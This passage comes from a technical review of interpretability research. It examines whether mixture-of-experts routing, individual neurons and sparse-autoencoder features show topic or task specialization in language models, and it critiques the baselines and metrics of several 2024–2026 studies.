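where E is the number of experts, fᵢ is the share of tokens that go to expert i, Pᵢ is the average probability that the router gives it, and α is 0.01. With four equally used experts, the sum multiplied by E is 4 × 4 × 0.25² = 1. If one expert has a share and an average probability of 0.7 and the others have 0.1 each, it is 4 × (0.7² + 3 × 0.1²) = 2.08. Gradient descent then lowers the router's probabilities for the overused expert.

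This loss makes it hard for an expert to handle only one topic. Suppose scientific papers make up 2 percent of the text, and the router sends each token to 8 of 64 experts. Under perfect balance, every expert receives 8/64 = 12.5 percent of all tokens. Even if an expert receives every token from the papers, they make up only 2/12.5 = 16 percent of its tokens, and the rest must come from other text. A topic that makes up half the text has to spread over several experts.

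In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) also argue that the loss can force tokens from the same topic to go to different experts when a batch, the set of examples processed in one training step, is small. Such a batch may cover only a few topics, but the loss still rewards spreading its tokens over all the experts. They did not test this. Unless the loss applies to smaller portions of each batch, the argument also seems weak for OLMoE, one of the models they study, because its batches of about four million tokens should cover many topics.

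Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues (2024), in *OLMoE*, also suspect that the load-balancing loss limits specialization by topic, but they kept it because some experts went unused without it. Routing hardly changed when they dropped the loss for fine-tuning, but it had already largely settled during pretraining, so this result doesn't show that balancing has no effect.

Other designs produce experts that specialize more clearly by topic. In *ReMoE* (2024), a standard eight-expert model spread the tokens from most topics almost evenly across its experts. A version that replaced the top-k choice with ReLU sent more than half of the tokens from scientific papers, program code and a technical question site to one expert in a middle layer. *EMO* (2026) makes all tokens in a document share a limited pool of experts during pretraining. Its groups of experts correspond to subject areas, and the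 full model performs as well as a standard one, so topic specialization is compatible with good performance. Neither result isolates the effect of the balancing loss.

### Topics, tokens and layers

Jiang and colleagues found no obvious topic experts in Mixtral. The router distributed tokens from physics and mathematics papers, biology abstracts and philosophy texts among the experts in very similar proportions. Only a set of artificially generated mathematics problems differed slightly. Syntax affected routing more visibly. The router often sent the word "self" in Python code to the same expert, and always did so with indentation, especially in the first and last layers.

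Neighbouring tokens often shared experts, but some sharing happens by chance. There are 28 ways to choose two of eight experts, and 15 of them include neither expert chosen for the previous token. If each pair were chosen independently and uniformly, neighbouring tokens would therefore share at least one expert with probability 1 − 15/28, or about 46 percent. The table compares this chance rate with the range across eight kinds of text in Mixtral.

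| Layer | Same first choice | At least one expert in common |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 12.5% | 46.4% |
| First | 13.6–14.9% | 44.9–49.9% |
| Middle | 23.6–28.4% | 61.6–67.0% |
| Last | 19.7–26.3% | 44.5–53.6% |

Neighbouring tokens share experts at close to the chance rate in the first layer and clearly more often in the middle one. In the last layer, the first choice repeats more often than chance, but the overlap between pairs is only slightly higher than chance for most kinds of text. The chance baseline is calculated for a router that uses all experts equally. If one expert were the first choice for 30 percent of tokens and the others for 10 percent each, the first choice would repeat 16 percent of the time even if neighbouring tokens were routed independently. The baseline also depends on how many experts there are and how many each token uses. With 8 of 64 experts per token, two random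 selections share at least one expert 68 percent of the time.

In *OpenMoE* (2024), a model with 32 experts per routed layer, the token itself largely determined which experts processed it. The fragment "ed" went to the same few experts whatever word it appeared in. One expert tended to receive "have", "has" and "had", and another tended to receive "can", "will" and "would". Experts specialised little by topic or programming language but more clearly by natural language. For example, both forms of Chinese tended to go to the same two experts. Token identity could explain this, because different languages mostly use different tokens. It could also explain why code and mathematics tended to go to one expert, which received many equals signs and line breaks. Routing differed little between layers, and it stayed the same after an early stage of training, even when the mix of training text changed.

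Muennighoff and colleagues found stronger topic preferences in OLMoE, which uses 8 of 64 experts per token. They define domain specialization as the share of a topic's tokens that reach a given expert, which would be 12.5 percent by chance. One expert in the first layer received nearly all the tokens from scientific papers, but as the earlier calculation shows, most of the tokens it processed may still have come from other text. General web text was spread much more evenly across experts.

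On the same measure, Mixtral stayed close to its chance level of 25 percent in every layer and topic. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest this is because its experts began as copies of one dense model and stayed similar. OLMoE also has more and smaller experts than Mixtral, which alone could explain the difference. Lasy and colleagues cite work by Park and colleagues (2025) in which routing became easier to interpret as the number of experts greatly increased.

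OLMoE's experts also specialized in particular tokens, and more so in later layers. In those layers, routing depended more on the token the model was about to predict than on the one it had just read. In a middle layer, one expert handled many religious words, another place names and another family terms. Such preferences can make experts appear to specialize in topics, because family terms, for example, are more common in books than in scientific papers. Routing also settled early, as in OpenMoE. After 1 percent of pretraining, up to about 60 percent of the top eight expert choices matched those of the finished model, compared with 12.5 percent by chance.

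Later studies give context a larger role. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) reports that when the same token appeared in different contexts, 86 percent of the experts it used were different, in contrast to OpenMoE. But its experts are rank-1, so each writes in only one direction and is more like a single neuron than one of Mixtral's large experts.

*A Declarative-Procedural Perspective on Expert Routing in Bilingual Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2026) found that tests of grammar and syntax favoured different but overlapping experts in a bilingual model. *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) calls an expert exclusive to a language only if that language dominates its routing. This definition avoids the problem with OLMoE's measure because it is based on how an expert's use divides between languages. The number of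 exclusive experts still depends on the threshold for dominance.

### Describing an expert's job

Uneven routing shows that an expert receives some tokens more often than others, but not that it has an identifiable function. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) examines both the tokens that OLMoE's experts receive and the tokens they promote. In late layers, experts promote increasingly distinctive sets of tokens, and they appear more specialized when the analysis uses fine categories than when it uses ten broad ones. The paper concludes that experts perform narrow operations, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language. Such an expert can have a clear function even though it receives text on every subject.

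Lasy and colleagues propose that an expert often has several unrelated functions. They used sparse autoencoders to find the 20 features that best predicted when the router would select each expert in OLMoE and in gpt-oss-20b, which uses 4 of 32 experts per token. They sorted descriptions of the features into about 50 clusters by meaning. An expert's features would all fall in one cluster if it had a single topic, and in about 16.6 clusters if they were random. The averages were 10.8 for OLMoE and 11.3 for gpt-oss-20b, roughly a third of the way from random features to a single topic. One expert responded both to instructions in C or C++ code and to herbs and spices.

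They suggest that this arrangement reduces interference, because an expert shared by topics that rarely occur together seldom has to process both at once. However, one cluster per expert is a strict standard for topic specialization. With about 50 clusters, a broad subject such as medicine might occupy several, so the result is stronger evidence against narrow topic experts than against broad ones.

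To test whether people could understand the routing, Lasy and colleagues had one language model describe each expert and another predict from the description which passages would use it. They scored the predictions with F1, which combines precision (the share of predicted uses that are real) with recall (the share of real uses that are predicted). RouterInterp's descriptions averaged 0.49 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.60 on OLMoE, while lists of each expert's most frequent tokens scored 0.30 and 0.34. Predicting that every passage uses the expert would score 0.26, because 15 percent of the test passages used it. The descriptions therefore capture some of the routing but miss much of it.

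F1 depends heavily on the mix of passages. Herbst and colleagues (2026) report scores above 0.8 for most experts, but half of their test passages used the expert, so always answering yes would score 0.67. They also drew their examples from the passages where the expert was most active, which are probably the easiest to recognise.

### Removing experts

An accurate description of when the router selects an expert still doesn't show that the expert is necessary for that job, or that it has no other. Lasy and colleagues discuss two recent experiments which, they point out, show that experts take part in a task or behaviour but don't show that they do nothing else. Lasby and colleagues (2026) removed half of a model's experts and kept most of its quality at writing code. Fayyaz and colleagues (2026) switched a model's refusals of unsafe requests on or off by disabling a small set of experts.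 In EMO, too, a small group of experts could work without most of the others, but this doesn't show that the experts in the group serve only one subject.

Showing that experts specialize would require a double dissociation between two sets of experts, and a comparison of each set with random sets that handle as many tokens. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) uses a method that could supply part of this evidence. It estimates how much each of Mixtral's 256 experts contributes to arithmetic, identifying languages and recalling capital cities. The method averages an expert's effect over many combinations of removed experts, so other experts that can compensate for its removal are less likely to hide its contribution.

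Routing statistics could also miss an expert's ability to process certain tokens if the router rarely sends it those tokens. Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *When Are Experts Misrouted?* that training scores only the route each token takes, so it gives no direct signal about whether another route would have worked better. Retraining only the last layer's router, with every expert frozen, changed how often two models solved competition mathematics problems. The tokens an expert usually receives therefore depend on how the router assigns them as well as on what the expert can do.

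The expert may also be the wrong unit for measuring specialization. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) ranks individual neurons inside experts by their contribution to chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese text and code. A strongly active neuron contributes little if its outgoing weights or the router's weight for its expert are small, so the ranking multiplies the neuron's activation by both. If the neurons for one subject are scattered across many experts, removing an expert could harm several subjects even when the neurons inside it are specialized.

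## Task-specific neurons in large language models and the effect of scale

Ranking individual neurons by their contribution to a task does not require choosing expert boundaries, and it also works in models without experts. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) ranked neurons this way to test whether different kinds of reasoning rely on different neurons. They used attribution patching, which estimates how much each neuron affects a model's choice between two answers.

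### Attribution patching on one pair of prompts

The method starts from a minimal pair, two prompts that differ in a single detail and have different right answers. "The keys on the table" should continue with "are", and "The key on the table" with "is". The computer runs the model on both prompts and records the activation z of every neuron in the feed-forward layers. It also calculates the gradient of m, the model's score for "are" minus its score for "is". The attribution of neuron i is

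aᵢ = (zᵢ(keys) − zᵢ(key)) × ∂m/∂zᵢ.

Suppose a neuron's activation is 2 for "keys" and 0.5 for "key", and m rises by 0.4 for each unit of activation. The attribution is (2 − 0.5) × 0.4 = 0.6. If the neuron's activation differs between the two nouns but has no influence on the verb, the gradient is zero and so is the attribution. The attribution is also zero if the neuron influences the verb but has the same activation for both nouns.

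The product estimates how much m would change if we gave the neuron its "keys" activation while the model read "key". Testing this directly takes a separate run for each neuron, and the smallest model in the study has 1.3 million neurons. The estimate is exact only if m changes linearly with z. If a later ReLU neuron passes on only the part of z above 1, the gradient at z = 0.5 is zero, and the estimate misses the effect of raising z to 2.

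Han and colleagues calculate attributions only at the last token before the answer and sum them over all pairs in a task. If a neuron responds to the plural in "keys" several tokens earlier, that activation is not counted. This favours neurons that help produce the answer over neurons that process the earlier words.

### Shared neurons within and across domains

The study covers 46 tasks in four domains that neuroscientists associate with separate networks in the human brain. Eight tasks test language, and 20 test formal reasoning, including arithmetic, logic and code. Nine test physical reasoning, such as whether an object floats, and nine test social reasoning, such as how someone feels after losing a competition. The six models date from 2024 and early 2025 and have between 24 and 123 billion parameters. For each task, Han and colleagues select the 0.1 percent of neurons with the highest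 positive attributions, or between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons depending on the model. They calculate the intersection over union (IoU) of the selected neurons for each pair of tasks.

The average IoU was 12.9 percent for two tasks in the same domain and 3.0 percent for two tasks in different domains. For two random lists that each contain a fraction p of the neurons, it would be about p/(2 − p), or 0.05 percent when p is 0.001. Even the lists for tasks in different domains therefore overlap about 60 times as much as random lists. In the smallest model, where each list has 1,311 neurons, two lists share 300 neurons at an IoU of 12.9 percent and 76 at 3.0 percent, while two random lists would share about one.

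Random lists are an easy baseline to beat, because the important neurons for all four domains are concentrated in the same middle and late layers. But even if every list were drawn at random from the same tenth of the neurons, the expected IoU would be only 0.5 percent.

Han and colleagues conclude that tasks from different domains rely on "largely distinct sets of neurons". This is true in the sense that about 94 percent of the neurons on one list are missing from the other. By the same standard, however, two tasks in the same domain also use largely distinct neurons, since about 77 percent are missing. The evidence for separate domains is the difference between the two overlaps, and this difference shrinks as the lists get longer:

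| Neurons selected per task | IoU, same domain | IoU, different domains | IoU, random lists | Same domain ÷ different domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 0.025% | 5.4 |
| 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 0.05% | 4.3 |
| 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 0.5% | 2.1 |
| 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 2.6% | 1.4 |

Longer lists overlap more by chance, but this explains little of the decline. Subtracting the random overlap from both figures in the last row raises the ratio only from 1.4 to 1.5. Tasks separate by domain mainly in the few most influential neurons. Further down the ranking, tasks from different domains share neurons almost as often as tasks from the same domain.

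### Damage in each domain

Han and colleagues test whether the selected neurons matter by choosing them on one task and changing their activations during another. They replace each neuron's activation with its value for the other prompt in the pair, so the model reads "keys" while these neurons behave as if it had read "key". An answer counts as correct only if the model also gets the other half of the pair right, so guessing scores 25 percent. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when both tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 points when they came from different domains. The table gives the drops in percentage points for each domain.

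| Domain | Own neurons, own tasks | Own neurons, other domains' tasks | Other domains' neurons, own tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

Language shows the clearest separation. For social reasoning, neither difference between same-domain and cross-domain damage is statistically significant (p = 0.074 and 0.146). This weakness is hard to see in the overall average because formal reasoning, whose 20 tasks account for 380 of the 580 same-domain combinations, dominates it. If each domain counted equally, the average drops would be 19.1 points for same-domain damage and 2.4 for cross-domain damage, still a large difference.

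The intervention removes information and also pushes the model towards the wrong answer. When Han and colleagues instead replaced activations with their averages in Qwen2.5-32B, same-domain damage fell from 32.9 to 8.0 points in formal reasoning and from 14.9 to 1.8 points in physical reasoning, while cross-domain damage was about 0.6 points for every domain. These neurons can therefore change the answer, but the model can usually answer without the information they carry. The experiment is better evidence that they are specialized than that they are necessary.

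### Similar words or similar computations

Tasks in the same domain also use similar words, which could make their neuron lists overlap. To test this, Han and colleagues automatically sorted the tasks into four groups. Groups based on neuron overlap matched the four domains with an adjusted Rand index of 0.78. Groups based on prompt similarity reached at most 0.39, using SBERT, a model that represents the meaning of whole sentences. Tasks in the same domain also shared more neurons than prompt similarity predicted. This remaining effect was 0.38 to 0.47 standard deviations with three simpler measures of similarity but only 0.14 with SBERT. Similar meaning may therefore explain a good part of the overlap within domains, and a better measure of meaning might explain more.

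These controls compare the prompts but not the answers. Most arithmetic tasks end in a number, and seven of the nine physical tasks use the same format, with two worked examples before the question. Since the method ranks neurons by their influence on the answer, tasks with similar answers could share neurons even if the reasoning differs. Formal reasoning also includes tasks with verbal answers, so a shared set of number neurons could explain only part of the overlap there.

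As a second check, the researchers applied the method to the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters. The model got both prompts right in 77 percent of language pairs but in no more than 9 percent of pairs in any other domain. Its same-domain overlap was 2.67 times its cross-domain overlap, compared with 3.5 to 5.9 times in the large models. Without the language tasks, the ratio fell to 1.57. The tasks and method therefore don't produce the full pattern in every model.

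Han and colleagues conclude that the pattern depends on a model's ability to do the tasks, and they describe the effect as an order of magnitude weaker in GPT-2 than in the large models. But by their own measure of effect size, GPT-2 scores 0.37 and the lowest-scoring large model scores 0.68. GPT-2 also differs from the large models in size, age, training text and lack of instruction tuning, so the comparison cannot show that the pattern depends on ability.

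### Overlap before training

GPT-2 is weak at most of these tasks, but it is still a trained model. In *Pre-carved Niches*, Li and Li (2026) trained Pythia-410M, a language model with 410 million parameters, from random weights and applied attribution patching after every training step. They used 14 tasks from three of the four domains and selected the top 1 percent of neurons (983) for each task. They measured overlap as the share of one task's selected neurons that were also selected for another task, so their figures are not directly comparable with the IoU.

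The strongest overlap was between two tasks in which the model must choose a singular or plural noun after a word such as "this" or "these". One task uses regular nouns and the other uses irregular ones. Before any training, their lists already shared 15.3 percent of their neurons, whereas random lists of this length would share 1 percent. The overlap was about 3.6 times the baseline of 4.2 percent, which is the two tasks' average overlap, after one training step, with a third task that puts an adjective before the noun. The baseline therefore compares this pair with two related pairs, not with task pairs in general.

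A network with random weights has not learned any functions, so the overlap must come from the prompts, the architecture and the method. One possible reason is that the prompts in the first two tasks end with "this" or "these", so each pair differs at the token where the method measures activations. About 40 percent of the selected neurons for these tasks are in the first layer, which depends most directly on that token. In the third task, both prompts end with the same adjective, and every first-layer attribution was exactly zero. But when Li and Li inserted a random word instead of an adjective, first-layer neurons were still selected, which this explanation does not predict. Li and Li do not identify the cause.

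During training, the overlap between the first two tasks stayed between 13 and 16 percent for 17 steps, then jumped by 6.7 percentage points. It fluctuated between 24 and 44 percent until step 80, when it jumped by 15.4 points to above 50 percent. A second training run also had two jumps, at steps 23 to 25 and 74 to 75. The exact sizes of the jumps are uncertain because the measurements alternate between two versions on odd and even steps, which adds a regular fluctuation.

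Membership in the shared group also kept changing. Only 165 neurons belonged to it at both step 24 and step 80, while 1,124 joined and left it at least three times. The amount of overlap can therefore stay steady even as the neurons in the group change.

Li and Li ranked neurons in two ways, by signed attribution and by its absolute size. Signed attribution, which Han and colleagues also use, selects neurons that support the right answer. Absolute size also selects neurons that strongly oppose it. The two lists for a task had an IoU of at most 0.28, so fewer than half of the neurons on one list were on the other. In artificial examples, changing the answer word replaced about 85 percent of a list. Li and Li warn that the numbers from these examples do not carry over to the real tasks, but the examples make the similarity of answers a more serious concern for the large models.

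The two studies agree in one respect. In Pythia-410M, the overlap rose well above its baseline only for language tasks, and language was the only domain in which the model was improving. Physical tasks shared about as many neurons with other domains as with one another, except for a brief rise around step 20. The overlap before training therefore undermines claims about near-identical tasks more than it undermines broader groupings, such as arithmetic with code.

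Both papers are preprints. Han and colleagues studied only fully trained models, so we don't know how much of the pattern would also appear in untrained copies. Li and Li followed two runs of one model for at most 165 steps out of the 143,000 in Pythia's standard training, and their main result concerns a single grammatical construction.

### Languages, subjects and whole weight matrices

Neurons divide differently when they are measured by their activity instead of their effect on an answer. *Decodable But Not Detachable* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee, 2026) compared each neuron's average activity on four kinds of text in three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. When the texts were English, Spanish, Chinese and program code, 0.65 to 1.14 percent of neurons had more than 60 percent of their activity on one kind. When the texts came from four groups of academic subjects, none of the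 939,008 neurons exceeded that threshold, although a simple classifier could identify the subject from the activations with over 85 percent accuracy.

Switching off the 2 percent of neurons most selective for one language (or for code) raised the loss on that kind of text by an average of 1.82 to 3.37 nats more than switching off random neurons. This makes the right token roughly 6 to 29 times less probable. The loss on the other kinds of text hardly changed. Switching off the neurons most selective for a subject did at most 2.4 times as much damage to performance on that subject as on the others.

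Armstrong and colleagues conclude that separate groups of neurons form only where the training data divides into different tokens. They did not vary the training data, so this is an interpretation. It seems to conflict with the results of Han and colleagues, who found separation between kinds of reasoning that mostly use English. The different measures could explain the conflict, because a neuron can be equally active on biology and physics questions but affect the answer to only one of them. The two studies agree that code and mathematics overlap. Switching off the code neurons lowered accuracy on mathematics word problems by 16 to 24 points more than switching off random neurons, and Han and colleagues found that arithmetic and code tasks share neurons.

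In *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025) report evidence against human-like domains. They studied three related models with about seven billion parameters each, and treated each weight matrix, such as an attention or feed-forward matrix in one layer, as a module. They used ChatGPT to label the cognitive skills required by questions in 174 datasets. They then pruned a model separately for each dataset and recorded how many weights survived in each matrix. They combined the two sets of results to link skills to matrices, and used the Louvain algorithm to divide the skills and the matrices into communities.

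The communities of skills did not match categories such as memory or social cognition, but the communities of matrices differed in their mix of skills. When Bhandari and colleagues trained only the matrices linked to a dataset's skills, the weights changed more than when they trained the same number of randomly chosen matrices, but there was no clear advantage in accuracy. Training every matrix worked best.

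These results do not rule out specialized neurons. Han and colleagues found that different domains use different neurons in the same layers, and a study of whole matrices would miss this. The links between skills and matrices also depend on which skills occur in the same datasets, so two skills that always occur together would seem to use the same matrices even if the model used different matrices for them. The training experiment tests where a model can learn something new, which may not be where it already does the task.

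*Discovering Decoupled Functional Modules in Large Language Models* (2026) returns to neurons and reports more positive results. It divides the neurons of a three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model into 10, 15 or 20 groups and finds groups for programming, mathematics and writing at all three settings. The group labels come from language-model summaries of texts that strongly activated each group, so they describe when the neurons are active, not which abilities depend on them.

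### Does scale increase modularity?

The available comparisons do not show that larger models are more modular because of their size. Among the six models that Han and colleagues studied, the ratio of same-domain to cross-domain overlap was highest in a 32-billion-parameter model (5.9) and lowest in models with 24 and 70 billion parameters (3.5 in both). These models come from four families with different designs and training data. Two of the families include models of different sizes:

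| Model | Parameters | IoU, same domain | IoU, different domains | Overlap ratio | Damage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 32 billion | 12.4% | 2.6% | 4.8 | 11.4 |
| Qwen2.5 | 72 billion | 14.2% | 3.5% | 4.1 | 11.2 |
| Mistral Small | 24 billion | 11.1% | 3.2% | 3.5 | 6.1 |
| Mistral Large | 123 billion | 12.5% | 2.9% | 4.3 | 8.5 |

The overlap ratio falls with model size in Qwen2.5 and rises in Mistral, so these two pairs of models show no consistent effect of size in this range. The Mistral models came out six months apart and may have been trained on different data. The averages also cover different sets of tasks, because the researchers left out tasks that a model could not do well enough.

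Armstrong and colleagues report an effect of scale. The average damage to the targeted kind of text rose from 1.82 to 2.19 to 3.37 nats as models grew from 1.5 to 3 to 7 billion parameters. But each model comes from a different family, and the share of selective neurons did not rise steadily. The increase in damage depends heavily on one result, 8.58 nats on Chinese in the largest model. The other three kinds of text average only about 1.6 nats in that model, less than the overall average in the smallest one. Differences in how much Chinese was in the training data, or in how the models split Chinese into tokens, could explain the Chinese result as well as size could.

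Zhang and colleagues compared T5 models of different sizes and found that larger ones need a smaller share of their neurons, but this is a finding about sparsity, not specialization.

Functions can be separate without aligning with single neurons, so a change in this alignment could also look like an effect of scale. Saha and colleagues tested how well parts of Pythia-410M separate syntax from meaning by using each part to find matching sentences. On a scale from 0 (no separation) to 1 (complete separation), groups of neurons scored 0.33 for syntax and 0.16 for meaning. After a flexible linear transformation of the activations, the scores rose to 0.94 and 0.66.

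The Pythia models offer a better test because they were trained on the same text in the same order. Li and Li cite a report that physical-reasoning tasks share distinctive neurons in the model with 2.8 billion parameters but not in those with 1.4 billion or 410 million. They have not measured this themselves and have only registered their predictions for a larger experiment. Even if the result holds, the tasks may share neurons in the larger model because it can do them rather than because of its size.

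Separating the two explanations would require comparing saved versions of Pythia models of different sizes that perform equally well on the same tasks, with untrained copies as baselines. If the larger models still separated the domains more clearly, size itself would probably be the cause. If the difference disappeared, it would be more accurate to say that modularity increases with ability.

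## Groups among sparse autoencoder features

Saha and colleagues separated syntax from meaning much better when they transformed Pythia's activations than when they grouped its neurons. One possible reason is that many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. If one neuron serves several functions, no grouping of neurons can fully separate those functions.

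### Superposition

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) attributes polysemantic neurons to a shortage of dimensions. A network represents a feature, a property of the input, as a direction in its activation space. A space with d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to one another, but a network can store more than d features if their directions overlap, an arrangement called superposition.

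Suppose a network stores three features in two dimensions, using directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The next layer computes the dot product of the activations with each direction, and a ReLU sets negative results to zero. When only the first feature is active, with strength 1, the dot products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so the ReLU leaves only the first feature, at its correct strength. When the first two features are both active with strength 1, the dot products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both features appear at half their strength. Superposition therefore works best when features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once. All three directions use the first dimension, so a neuron in that position would be polysemantic.

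### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train to recover such directions from a model whose weights stay fixed. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, write it as

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc), x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec.

Here x is the list of a model's activations at one place for one token. The encoder converts x into a longer list f(x), with one number for each learned feature. The activation function σ ensures that no number is negative and that most are zero. Each feature also has a direction, which is a column of W_dec. The decoder multiplies the directions by the numbers in f(x) and adds them up to form x̂, a reconstruction of x. Training minimizes

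‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f(x)),

where S penalizes reconstructions that use many features and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The number of features, called the dictionary size, is the researcher's choice.

### Counting which features fire together

In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for groups of SAE features that tend to fire in the same stretches of text. They call these groups lobes, by analogy with the brain. Their main analysis uses an SAE with about 16,000 features, trained on the residual stream of the language model Gemma-2-2b after layer 12. The residual stream is the running list of numbers that every layer adds to. On average, 41 features are active on each token.

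The researchers ran 50,000 documents through the model and divided each into at most four blocks of 256 tokens. They counted a feature as firing when its number in f(x) exceeded 1, and counted two features as co-occurring when both fired in the same block, even if they fired on distant tokens. Suppose two features, A and B, have these counts over 1,000 blocks:

| | B fires | B does not fire | Total |
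|---|---|---|---|
| A fires | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| A does not fire | 20 | 880 | 900 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The phi coefficient is the product of the two counts where the features agree, minus the product of the two where they differ, divided by the square root of the product of the four totals:

φ = (80 × 880 − 20 × 20) / √(100 × 900 × 100 × 900) = 70,000/90,000 = 0.78.

A phi of 1 means the features always fire in the same blocks, and a phi of 0 means their firing is unrelated. Unrelated features with these totals would share 10 blocks instead of 80.

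Li and colleagues also tried four other measures, which differ in how they treat very common and very rare features. Jaccard similarity is the number of blocks where both features fire divided by the number where at least one fires, which is 80/120 = 0.67 for A and B. It can be high for unrelated features that fire often. Two unrelated features that each fire in 900 of the 1,000 blocks would share about 810 blocks and score 810/990 = 0.82, although their phi is 0. The simple matching coefficient is the share of blocks where both features fire or neither does, so it can be high for features that rarely fire. Two features that each fire in 10 blocks, but never together, score higher than A and B (0.98 against 0.96) because neither fires in the other 980 blocks.

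### Lobes and directions

Spectral clustering then used only the co-occurrence scores to divide the features into lobes. With two lobes, one was active mainly on code and mathematics and the other on English text. With three, the English lobe split into one for short messages and dialogue, such as chat comments and parliamentary proceedings, and one for scientific papers. Li and colleagues labeled the lobes by running 10,000 documents through the model and recording which lobe had the largest share of its features firing in each block. All five co-occurrence measures produced a code and mathematics lobe.

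The researchers then tested whether features in the same lobe also have similar directions. First, they clustered the features by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions and compared these clusters with the lobes. They measured the agreement with adjusted mutual information, which reflects how well one grouping can be predicted from the other and is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical groupings. Second, they trained a logistic regression, a simple classifier, to predict a feature's lobe from its direction, and tested it on the 20% of features held out of training. Lobes based on phi matched the directions best in both tests.

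They shuffled the labels of the direction-based clusters for the first baseline and replaced the directions with random ones for the second. The real scores were 954 and 74 standard deviations above these baselines, so chance cannot explain the match. But like the Z-scores for the n-cut, these figures don't measure how close the match is. With two equal groups and 16,000 features, an adjusted mutual information of only about 0.06 would be 954 standard deviations above chance.

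### Topics or modules

Features can share a lobe without taking part in the same computation. A feature for closing brackets and one for variable names will fire in many of the same blocks because both occur in code, even if neither affects the other. Blocks of 256 tokens are long enough to capture the subject of a passage, so the method would find topic groups even in a model with no separate parts. The match between lobes and directions shows that features that fire on similar texts tend to point in similar directions, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that they have not explained why.

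In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) show that word statistics alone can produce such clusters. They trained a small autoencoder on lists recording which of 10,000 words occur in passages from Wikipedia. The network learned to compress and reconstruct each list, with no information about word order and no prediction task. When it had only 200 dimensions, the directions for words with related meanings formed clusters. The clusters weakened with 800 dimensions but returned when the researchers added weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

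Overlapping directions can help when features occur together. If "December" and "Christmas" have similar directions, the presence of one word helps to reconstruct the other. Sharing directions also allows smaller weights. In an idealized case, the squared weights add up to about 10,000 when 10,000 words are kept distinct, but only about 200 when the model uses the words' correlations in 200 dimensions. A language model trained with weight decay could therefore place features from the same topic close together without giving them a separate circuit.

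Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models*, reach a similar view by analysing the SAE's loss. A topic model treats each document as a mixture of themes. If an activation list is the sum of many small contributions, each in the direction of one theme, then finding the most probable mixture means minimizing the SAE's loss, under some simplifying assumptions. They conclude that features are better understood as components of themes than as controls for a model's behaviour. Their method applies to embeddings of whole documents or images, so it supports the topic explanation of lobes only indirectly.

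The two baselines in the lobes study can't distinguish topics from modules, because both break every link between a feature's direction and the texts that activate it. A more informative baseline would repeat the analysis on an SAE trained on a language model with random weights. If lobes appeared there too, they would not be evidence of anything the model had learned. This could happen, because Heap and colleagues (2025) found that SAEs trained on models with random weights can still produce features with plausible descriptions.

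Removing a lobe would test its function more directly, but Li and colleagues did not try this. Armstrong and colleagues caused selective damage by switching off code neurons, which makes it plausible that the code lobe matters particularly for code. But they chose those neurons in a different way, so their result doesn't show what removing the lobe would do.

### Different dictionaries, different features

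Using a different SAE on the same model can change which features co-occur. Leask and colleagues give the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might learn six features, one for each colour and each shape, so "blue" and "square" both fire on a blue square. A larger one might learn nine features, one for each combination, because the sparsity penalty favours using one feature over two. A blue square then activates only the "blue square" feature, and there are no separate "blue" and "square" features to co-occur.

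Larger dictionaries also split features. One feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, became three in a larger SAE, one each for letters, digits and encoded text. Leask and colleagues inserted features from a larger SAE into a smaller one trained on GPT-2 to find out how much of the larger dictionary was new. Some features improved the reconstruction by adding information the smaller SAE had missed, and others duplicated features it already had. According to *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), only about a third of the features are new when the dictionary doubles.

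In a related problem called absorption, a general feature fails to fire on tokens where a more specific one fires. For example, a feature for words starting with L may not fire on "lion" because "lion" has its own feature. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports average absorption rates of up to about 0.35, with higher rates in larger and sparser dictionaries. Absorption would affect the lobes less than a graph linking features that fire on the same token, because the general and specific features can still both fire somewhere in a block of 256 tokens.

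Two SAEs of the same size can also learn different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. When the SAEs had about 131,000 features and were trained on the language model Llama 3 8B, only 30 percent of the features had a close counterpart in the other SAE. The share was 42 percent for SAEs with about 33,000 features trained on the much smaller Pythia-160M, and larger SAEs had a smaller share of matching features. The lobes study used SAEs from Gemma Scope, a public collection in which every SAE started from the same random seed, so comparing lobes within the collection would not reveal differences caused by the starting weights.

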